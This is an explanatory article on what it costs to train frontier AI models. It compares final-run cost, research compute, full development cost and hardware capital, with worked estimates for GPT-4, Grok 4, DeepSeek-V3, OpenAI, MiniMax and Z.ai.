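# The cost of training frontier AI models: compute, data, energy and engineering as barriers to entry

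## What training a frontier model takes and what counts as its cost

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest available at the time. OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude are examples. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the calculation that sets them. Training needs specialized chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. It also needs text and practice tasks for the model to learn from, and people who know which calculations to run.

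The cost of training a frontier model depends heavily on what one counts. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million by one measure and $800 million by another. The smaller figure is the value that the machines lost during one training run, plus the electricity. The larger is what the machines cost to buy. People use "training cost" for either figure, and for at least two other sums.

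### How a model is made

Frontier companies publish little about how they train their models, so the stages of training are easiest to follow in a smaller model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released its Olmo 3 models with their data, code and training logs. Most developers who share a model release it only as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters but not necessarily what went into them. Olmo 3 is not a frontier model. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, and the institute had 1,024 chips to train it, while a frontier company uses tens of thousands.

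The first and largest stage is pre-training. The model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. After every batch, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text in about 45 days. Two short stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents. Together they took two or three days, and the team counts them as part of pre-training.

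After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour and skills. The Olmo team trained its model first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A task together with its grader is called a training environment. A short program can grade a mathematics problem by comparing the answer with the correct one, but grading an essay takes a person or another model.

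Reinforcement learning uses chips differently from pre-training because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them. Running a trained model is called inference, which most people associate with serving customers, but here it is part of training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured this inference in Olmo 3. The reasoning version's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Writing them used 87% of the energy in that version's own post-training, and the chips assigned to adjusting the parameters were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for attempts.

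Developers run experiments before any of this. Testing every mixture of data at full size would take too much computing, so the Olmo team compared mixtures on models of up to one billion parameters, worked out the recipe on models of seven billion or fewer, and then applied it to the large one. Some choices can't be settled on small models. For the stage of worked examples, the team trained four copies of the large model side by side, each with a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments), on 256 chips apiece for 36 hours. Developers also use computing time to have models write training data. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

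### Counting the computing

Frontier models are trained on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. They sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Their work is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, can perform at most about 989 trillion FLOP a second at the precision common in training. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for numbers from memory or from other chips. FLOP utilization is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful training work.

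At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 396 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. A training run that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore take about 700,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on a thousand chips. Multiplying the chip-hours by an hourly price gives the cost of the compute. At 20% utilization, the same run would take 59 days and the compute bill would double, without producing a better model.

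Olmo 3's large pre-training run was about this size, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Ettinger and colleagues report 41% utilization for it, but Morrison and colleagues count about 1.05 million chip-hours, more than 41% utilization would imply. The 41% describes the chips at working speed, while the chip-hours also include crashes and restarts. Outside estimators who know only a model's FLOP have to guess both the utilization and the time lost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and considerably less for reinforcement learning.

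### Four sums with one name

Most published figures for the cost of a model refer to its final training run, which produces the released model and includes post-training. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues calculate a cost of $2.75 million by pricing 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. Those 56 days include side-by-side trials of learning rates, which could equally be counted as experiments instead of part of the final run.

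Research compute is a wider measure that covers all the computing a developer uses to create models, including experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and the final runs, but not serving customers. At the same $2 an hour, the 8.34 million chip-hours that Morrison and colleagues count for developing the whole Olmo 3 family would cost nearly $17 million. That excludes the computing for synthetic data, which the team made on a different machine. The full development cost adds staff and data to research compute. The last measure is the capital needed to own the machines, or to reserve them for long enough that another company is willing to buy them.

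A hypothetical model shows how much the four can differ. Its final training run uses 20,000 accelerators for 2,000 hours, a little under three months. The developer has 25,000 accelerators in total and runs research on them for 8,000 hours of the year.

| Sum | What it includes | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 40 million chip-hours at $2.50 | $100 million |
| Research compute | 200 million chip-hours at $2.50, final run included | $500 million |
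| Full development cost | Research compute, 300 staff at $1 million each, $100 million of data | $900 million |
| Capital to own the machines | 25,000 accelerators at $60,000 each, with servers and networking | $1.5 billion |

A newspaper could correctly report this model's cost as either $100 million or $1.5 billion. The second sum includes the first, and the third includes the second. The capital should not be added to them, because the hourly price already covers the use of the machines. If the project fails, salaries and rent are sunk costs, which the developer cannot recover, but it can use the machines to train the next model or sell them at a discount.

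The real figures for GPT-4 have a similar spread. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of its whole development at $90 million, excluding staff, compared with $40 million for the final run and $800 million to buy the machines. These are outside estimates for a model more than three years old, and they leave out the cost of buying data and building the data centre. The prices are out of date, but the twentyfold gap between using the machines and buying them is still relevant. The $40 million figure is more useful for judging whether a product can pay for itself, but a newcomer without machines has to consider the $800 million.

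### Buying, renting and amortizing

There are three ways to count the cost of the same chips. The purchase price is the full amount paid for the equipment. The rental price is what a cloud company charges per hour, which has to cover its electricity, building, idle machines and profit. The amortized cost is the share of the purchase price assigned to the time the equipment is used for one purpose.

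To amortize, one needs a view of how fast the equipment loses value. Cottier and colleagues tie this to progress in chips: as newer accelerators deliver more arithmetic per dollar, an old one is worth less, and on their figures it keeps about 72% of its value after a year. Over a short run the loss is roughly

amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 the yearly rate of loss. For the invented model, with new equipment at $60,000 per chip, the final run comes to about $88 million before electricity. Renting the same hours cost $100 million. Buying the 20,000 chips would take $1.2 billion. In the historical data of Cottier and colleagues the distance between renting and amortizing was larger, with cloud prices giving about twice the amortized figure on average.

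The annual cost of an AI data centre depends heavily on how long its computing equipment is assumed to last before it becomes obsolete. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion as the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre, a site whose computers can draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. In the model behind that estimate, Epoch AI spreads the outlay over the life of the equipment, which gives about $8.5 billion a year including running costs. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

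When a developer rents computing equipment, another company has to buy it. In 2024 OpenAI owned hardly any computing equipment and trained its models in Microsoft's data centres, according to an Epoch AI estimate based on press reports. Owners who build on that scale want to know that the tenant will stay, so developers sign for years of capacity in advance. These commitments also lead to confusing headlines. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) took its $518 billion figure from Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the full document, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic booked $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945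 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). None of these three figures is the cost of training a model. The commitments are promises to pay for future capacity, much of which will presumably serve customers.

### Memory inside the price of a chip

Training cost figures include the cost of memory, even in studies that don't follow the memory chip market and its shortage. Every accelerator carries high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory mounted next to the processor, and the accelerator's price includes it. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of what the main US chip designers spent on components in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. The later share could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if every component's cost were at one extreme or the other of its range.

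The 63% is memory's share of component cost, which covers only the accelerator's parts and assembly. Memory is a smaller share of what a developer pays, because Epoch AI's figure leaves out networking, cooling, buildings and everything else around the accelerator, and the selling price also includes the designer's profit. For example, if an accelerator has $6,000 of components and sells for $30,000, memory accounts for $3,780, or about 13% of the selling price. Adding the server and network, using the mark-ups that Cottier and colleagues derived from older Nvidia systems, brings the cost per chip to about $60,000 and memory's share down to about 6%. If memory doubled in price, the components would cost $3,780 more, but the increase for the developer would depend on how much Nvidia or another designer chose to absorb. No fixed percentage can therefore be used to remove the effect of memory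 prices from chip prices.

### Expensive inputs and scarce inputs

An input can keep a developer out because it is too expensive or because the developer cannot get it in time at any ordinary price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) compares examples of both in the supply chain for accelerators. The most advanced logic wafers, which manufacturers cut into processors, are also used for phones and personal computers. The four leading US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of these wafers in 2024 and 2025, so a designer who wanted more could outbid a phone maker. High-bandwidth memory has hardly any users outside AI to outbid. All three of its main suppliers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix, which would still take time to build.

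The scarcity of an input can change within a year or so. In late 2024 the scarcest input was advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, but the shortage eased during 2025 as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC added capacity. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

Expense and scarcity also overlap, since a shortage pushes prices up and a high enough offer will sometimes free capacity that seemed unavailable. SpaceX built data centres for its own use and now rents part of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes. A workable way to distinguish the two is by what an extra dollar does. An input is expensive if the dollar moves an existing machine from one user to another, and scarce if it buys only a place in the queue. By that test, computing capacity as a whole was at least partly scarce in the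 spring of 2026. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year, but according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the industry was still not buying enough to meet demand. A new company with $1.5 billion could afford the invented model's 25,000 accelerators and still find that the next deliveries were promised to a buyer who had signed two years earlier.

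## The price of the final training run

Outsiders can estimate the final training run more easily than a developer's other spending, because its cost follows from four numbers: how much arithmetic the run needs, how fast the chips are, how much of that speed goes into useful work, and what a chip costs per hour. Denain and Wu combine them as

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × FLOP utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

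The 3,600 converts seconds into hours, so the division gives the run's chip-hours.

### What the largest known run would cost

As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilization, it does about 1.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations an hour, so a run of that size would take about 401 million chip-hours and cost $0.8 billion at $2 per chip-hour. On 100,000 chips it would last 167 days, which is long but realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that runs stop making economic sense beyond about nine months.

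The figure of 35% utilization is realistic too. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Epoch AI calculates from the model's size and the amount of training data that this training took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Together, these figures imply that the chips averaged 35% of their peak performance over those hours. Few developers publish enough information for this check, and Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute. Utilization depends on how well engineers keep the chips supplied with work, and some runs do much worse than Meta's.

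Denain and Wu combine their 15% to 35% range for pre-training with prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, these ranges give the following costs.

| FLOP utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 401 million | $0.60 billion | $0.80 billion | $1.20 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $0.84 billion | $1.12 billion | $1.69 billion |
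| 15% | 936 million | $1.40 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.81 billion |

The highest cost is nearly five times the lowest. Denain and Wu treat the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles, so a run that combines the worst utilization with the worst price is unlikely. Still, two careful people could estimate the cost of the same run at $0.7 billion and $1.8 billion without either making a mistake. Low utilization also lengthens the run. At 15% utilization, it would take 390 days on 100,000 chips, and the developer would need more than 40,000 extra chips to finish within nine months.

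Reinforcement learning can raise the cost further, since Denain and Wu assume a utilization of only 5% to 20% for this stage. If a fifth of the FLOP in the example went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the rest ran at 35%, the total would be about 602 million chip-hours, or $1.2 billion at $2 an hour. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can lower the cost, because chips work faster with them. For models trained that way, Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At that peak and 35% utilization, the example costs only $0.52 billion, although chips tend to reach a smaller share of the higher speed.

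The FLOP count is also often a guess. If a developer discloses a model's size and training data, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a good figure. If it discloses neither, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, Epoch AI gave a range of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and labelled the estimate speculative. At 35% utilization and $2 an hour, that range implies a cost of $80 million to $320 million.

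Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. It estimated that the training took 246 million chip-hours on H100s, based on xAI's statements about the previous model, Grok 3, and assumptions about how far the company had scaled up. It then priced those hours at rental rates of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, and separately by adding the loss in value of purchased chips to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both methods gave $490 million. This agreement supports the hourly price, but it doesn't test the number of hours, because both calculations use the same estimate.

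The $490 million figure is the best published estimate for the largest known run, but it may be too low. To do 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to deliver 57% of their 16-bit peak, far more than Meta's did. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, or the estimate of either FLOP or chip-hours may be wrong. Epoch AI calls xAI's public statements vague and its own estimates of both quantities very uncertain. A cost nearer $800 million would fit the FLOP figure at least as well.

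### Three ways to price a run

The main source for the longer history is a study by Cottier and colleagues. It used three methods to examine models released from October 2015 to the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when released. The first version covered up to 45 models, and the latest covers 41.

The first method adds the cost of electricity to the amortized cost of the hardware, which the team calculated from the prices of the chips, the rest of the server and the network. The second method uses cloud rental prices. Listed prices vary with the length of the contract, and the team used those for a three-year commitment, which were closest to the quotes it got from cloud companies. The third method covers the whole development of a model. It multiplies the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4 to allow for experiments and failed attempts, and adds the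 pay of researchers and engineers. This takes more work, so the team did it for only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3.

The first two methods use the same chip-hours, so the roughly twofold gap between their results comes entirely from what each includes in the hourly price. Google's models are the hardest to price because Google designs its TPUs for itself and has never sold the ones in the study, so they have no purchase price. The team estimated what a TPU costs to make and what a comparable Nvidia chip would sell for, then chose a value between the two, about $5,000 per chip. On that basis, the final run for Gemini Ultra cost Google $30 million. A customer renting the same machines would have paid considerably more, and both sums would be correct. The third method gives larger totals because it includes more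 costs.

The estimates could be compared with real costs for only two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open-weight model that an international research collaboration released in 2022, the project's grant and the final run's share of its energy use imply a true cost of about $1.2 million. The rental estimate was too high, at $2 million, and the amortized estimate was too low, at $0.8 million to $0.9 million. Both models are small by current standards, so the comparison doesn't show which method suits a frontier company in 2026, but it does show that estimates can be off by a factor of two or more even when the chip-hours are public.

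The team's own error margins are wider. It expects the true amortized cost to be between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate for models trained on Nvidia chips, and between 0.2 and 5 times for those trained on TPUs. The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 therefore corresponds to a range of $12 million to $160 million, and the study can't establish whether GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra cost more.

The third method also breaks down the development cost of each of the four models. Research and engineering staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost, including the company shares they received as pay, or 19% to 33% when those shares are excluded. With shares included, accelerators made up roughly a quarter to a third of the total, other server components 15% to 22%, the network between servers 9% to 13%, and energy 2% to 6%.

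Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, which the team that made the estimates thinks is unusually high. Google's own chips kept hardware costs low, and the model's paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. The team had to guess how much of their working time most of these contributors spent on the model, so company accounts are a better guide to staff costs. The cost of the final run alone, which excludes staff, averaged 44% for accelerators, 29% for the rest of the server, 17% for the network and 9% for energy across the larger sample.

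### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual cost estimates, because an error that changes every year's cost by the same factor does not affect it. In the latest version of the study, the amortized cost of a frontier run grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew 2.5 times a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.1. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a 2024 summary of the first version, reported the same 2.4 for amortized costs, but with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, and 2.6 for rental prices. The growth rate depends more on which models are included than on which method is used. Without the models trained on TPUs, amortized costs grew about threefold each year.

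From this trend, Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and 3.8 years of growth at 2.4 times a year would bring that to about $1.1 billion. The low and high ends of the growth rate's confidence interval give about $0.6 billion and $2.4 billion.

The published cost of the most expensive training run has fallen below the forecast. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database at each date, in 2023 dollars. By July 2026 the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, while the trend implied about $740 million. A year earlier, costs were above the trend, which implied about $310 million for July 2025. xAI released Grok 4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates its cost at $490 million.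 The published figures have fallen behind since then because no later model has a higher estimate.

This may only mean that developers have stopped disclosing enough to produce one. The database gives costs for only some of its models and lacks them for some important ones. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has no compute figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But some flagship models do take less compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, because the company was under pressure to release and had not yet worked out how to make good use of much larger post-training. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more than GPT-4.5, and thought that GPT-5 had probably used more compute in total than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included.

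Indirect evidence suggests that at least one final training run has cost more than $1 billion. At 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, a run costs $1 billion at 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a quarter more than the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year and training cost 3.5-fold. Cost grows more slowly mostly because chips have improved. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If Grok 4 cost $490 million, a model on the 3.5-fold trend would have cost $1.7 billion a year later.

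The leading companies can afford a billion-dollar training run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so such a run would have used about a tenth of that. However, much of the $10 billion went on serving customers and on experiments, and we can't work out the cost of any single run from the total.

Statements by executives are of limited help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. He later put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at a few tens of millions of dollars. His earlier figure may have referred to other companies' runs or to models that were never released. In August 2026 the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported, in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, that Jeetu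 Patel had put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion. Patel is the president of Cisco, which sells networking equipment for data centres. His figure came without a definition, so it could refer to the final run or to all the research behind a model.

Even if the final run for one of the newest models costs a billion dollars, runs further behind the frontier cost much less. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, over 30 models had reached the scale of GPT-4 by June 2025, and training at that scale costs tens of millions of dollars. If chips continue to improve at their recent rate, the $0.8 billion run in the example would cost about $0.54 billion a year later. The price of the final run keeps newcomers away from the frontier mainly because the computation used in frontier runs grows faster than its price falls.

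### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model whose overall performance it described as comparable to that of leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, calculated from the hours used on H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

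| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The sum is consistent with the other details DeepSeek gives. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2,664,000. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, the pre-training would have lasted 54 days. The company reports that it finished in less than two months without returning to an earlier version of the model.

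The number of hours is also plausible for the amount of arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To do this in the reported pre-training hours, the chips had to deliver 35% of their 16-bit peak, the same share as Meta's. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, and relative to that faster peak the share is only about 23%.

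*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and gets a similar result of 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its cost estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes a lower price per operation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions that some people have doubted DeepSeek's numbers. The arithmetic gives no reason to doubt the hours, though it can't prove that DeepSeek recorded them correctly.

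Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek-V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* describes Llama's performance as comparable or worse. The two developers trained on similar amounts of text, but Meta's model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek's uses. So the saving comes almost entirely from doing less arithmetic per token, and DeepSeek's skill lay in designing a model that could do so without losing quality. DeepSeek could also learn from what others had published, which lowers costs for any later developer.

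Other developers have disclosed runs of a similar size, several of which appear in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Apertus-70B, a Swiss open-weight model, took about 6 million chip-hours on H200s, a later version of the H100. Some published figures cover less of the training than DeepSeek's. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a cost of $0.53 million for its M1 model, but this covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. It excludes what MiniMax had already paid to pre-train the model that M1 was built on.

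Directly after the total, DeepSeek's researchers state that it covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. In an ablation experiment, developers remove or change one element of a design to find out how much it contributes. The total also leaves out staff and data collection, because it is based on an hourly rate for chips. DeepSeek used another of its models, R1, to add reasoning skills during post-training, and the 5,000 chip-hours for that stage can't include the development of R1. The $2 rate is an assumed market price, so the total doesn't show what the company paid. At the $60,000 per accelerator used for the invented model above, buying a cluster of 2,048 chips would cost about $120 million.

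A fair comparison for DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the cost of the final training runs of other models available at about the same time. Anthropic told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that figure also refers to the final run, DeepSeek's run cost perhaps a fifth to a tenth as much. That is a large saving, but much smaller than a comparison with an American company's spending on data centres would suggest.

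The run was also small compared with the largest later ones, such as Grok 4, which was released seven months later and used about 150 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. For a company that already had the chips and a tested design, the final run was one of the smaller expenses in matching the leading models of late 2024. DeepSeek's chief executive said in an interview that money had never been the company's problem and that the obstacle was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China.

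## Experiments, failed runs and other research compute

DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure leaves out the experiments that led to its final run. Experiments and other research cost several times as much as the final runs at the few companies where outsiders can estimate both. Whether this spending keeps newcomers out depends on how much of it they have to repeat.

### What the money buys besides the released model

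Small tests like those for Olmo 3 are only the first step. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so a promising idea has to pass larger and more expensive tests before developers use it in a final run.

Developers also do test runs, which Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", before they commit to a large run. If a final run costs $500 million and an untested change has a one-in-five chance of ruining it, the expected loss is $100 million. A $50 million test run that reliably catches the problem would therefore save twice its cost on average.

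Generating synthetic data can take more computing than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. If a developer used all the generated data, producing it would take about a third as much arithmetic as training a model of the same size on it. But developers discard much of it. If they keep one draft in ten, generation takes more than three times as much arithmetic as training, and chips run at lower utilization during generation.

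Some of the compute goes into models that customers never see. A large training run can fail outright or produce a model no better than a cheaper one the company already has. Researchers' own use of AI is a newer cost. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and test programs) had recently been doubling about every month. The estimate values this use at the prices customers pay, which are presumably higher than OpenAI's own cost.

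Even the small Olmo 3 project used most of its compute outside its most prominent run, the final run of its large reasoning model. That run took about 1.4 million of the family's 8.34 million chip-hours, or a sixth, although the rest also includes the compute for the other models that the institute released.

### Why a leader explores more than it executes

A company at the frontier doesn't know which of its ideas will work, and it can't find out by looking at anyone else's model. If it had 1,000 ideas for a $500 million run, it might test them all at a thousandth of the full size, then test the best 100 at a hundredth.

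| Round | Number of runs | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests | 1,000 | $0.5 million | $500 million |
| Second tests | 100 | $5 million | $500 million |
| Third tests | 10 | $50 million | $500 million |
| Final run | 1 | $500 million | $500 million |

If a developer spends $500 million on each of three rounds of tests and the same on the final training run, the final run accounts for a quarter of the $2 billion total. A competitor who already knew the winning recipe could skip the tests and spend $500 million. Real research is messier, since ideas interact and some show their value only at full scale, but experiments still cost more than the final run because the developer has to test many ideas to find the recipe.

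Denain and Wu argue that frontier companies have to pay to find out which of many plausible directions work at scale, while companies behind them can pick up ideas from publications and rumours, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on that.

A leading developer also has to keep exploring after a success. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. When products age that fast, a company has to work on the next model, and probably the one after it, while it is still selling the current one.

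### How much of research spending goes to final runs

The best evidence on the size of the imbalance comes from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents disclosed their spending on research compute. In March, Denain and Wu compared those figures with their own estimates of the cost of the companies' final training runs. They also compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

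| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The research totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from company accounts. The evidence for OpenAI's total is weaker because it comes from press reports on documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and counted another $1 billion for research compute, whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If the period was three years,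 the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would be 8%. If the $1 billion was the full research cost, the share would be 12%.

Epoch AI also estimated the cost of OpenAI's final runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest of them, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. It based the number of chips partly on satellite imagery of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million, so this one run probably accounts for most of the $480 million. The high end of all three gives $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the research total. The exact share spent on final runs is therefore uncertain, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for them to be the main expense.

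Companies pay for a model's development months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. They compared MiniMax's spending with its releases in 2025, and Z.ai's with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025. One quarter is a rough estimate of the delay. OpenAI, for example, probably finished training GPT-4.5 in September 2024 and released it in February 2025.

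Rapid growth makes it harder to match research spending to the models it supports. When a company's budget multiplies every year, much of the current year's research is for larger models due for release in later years. Final runs then appear to take a smaller share of spending than they would if spending were tracked for a single model from first experiment to release.

MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. MiniMax did not disclose enough to determine the model's training compute, but Denain and Wu estimate that the run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share for MiniMax's final runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the research spending in the calculation still includes the Hailuo experiments.

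Denain and Wu's research total for MiniMax may also be too low. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, the true twelve-month total was higher and the share for final runs was below 22.6%. For Z.ai, the same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the second half of 2024. Either spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next, or the two calculations count different things. Denain and Wu's total for Z.ai covers only fees to outside computing providers and leaves out hardware that the company owned or leased, so the true share for final runs may be lower here too.

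To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with the ranges for utilization and price described in the previous section. Each simulation applied one price and one set of utilization rates to every model, because they think both depend mostly on the market and the period. This makes the final ranges wider by keeping errors in individual models from cancelling out. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives a utilization of 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. The same training would cost about three times as much at the middle of the lower range as at the middle of the higher one.

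All these shares are of spending. Shares of computation would be different because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs: jobs fail, researchers stop to debug them, and machines sit idle between tests. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30% utilization and its other research only 15%, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the money but about 17.5% of the FLOP.

The multiples of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used to allow for experiments and failures appear too low. The shares in the table correspond to multiples of 4.4 for MiniMax, 8.1 for Z.ai and 10.4 for OpenAI. The comparison isn't exact, since a year's spending includes abandoned projects and work on later models, but the larger multiples are a better guide to what a company must spend in a year to keep producing models.

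### Separating research from serving customers

Epoch AI was able to separate research compute from the cost of serving customers at Anthropic and the two Chinese companies, and it also did so in its estimate for OpenAI.

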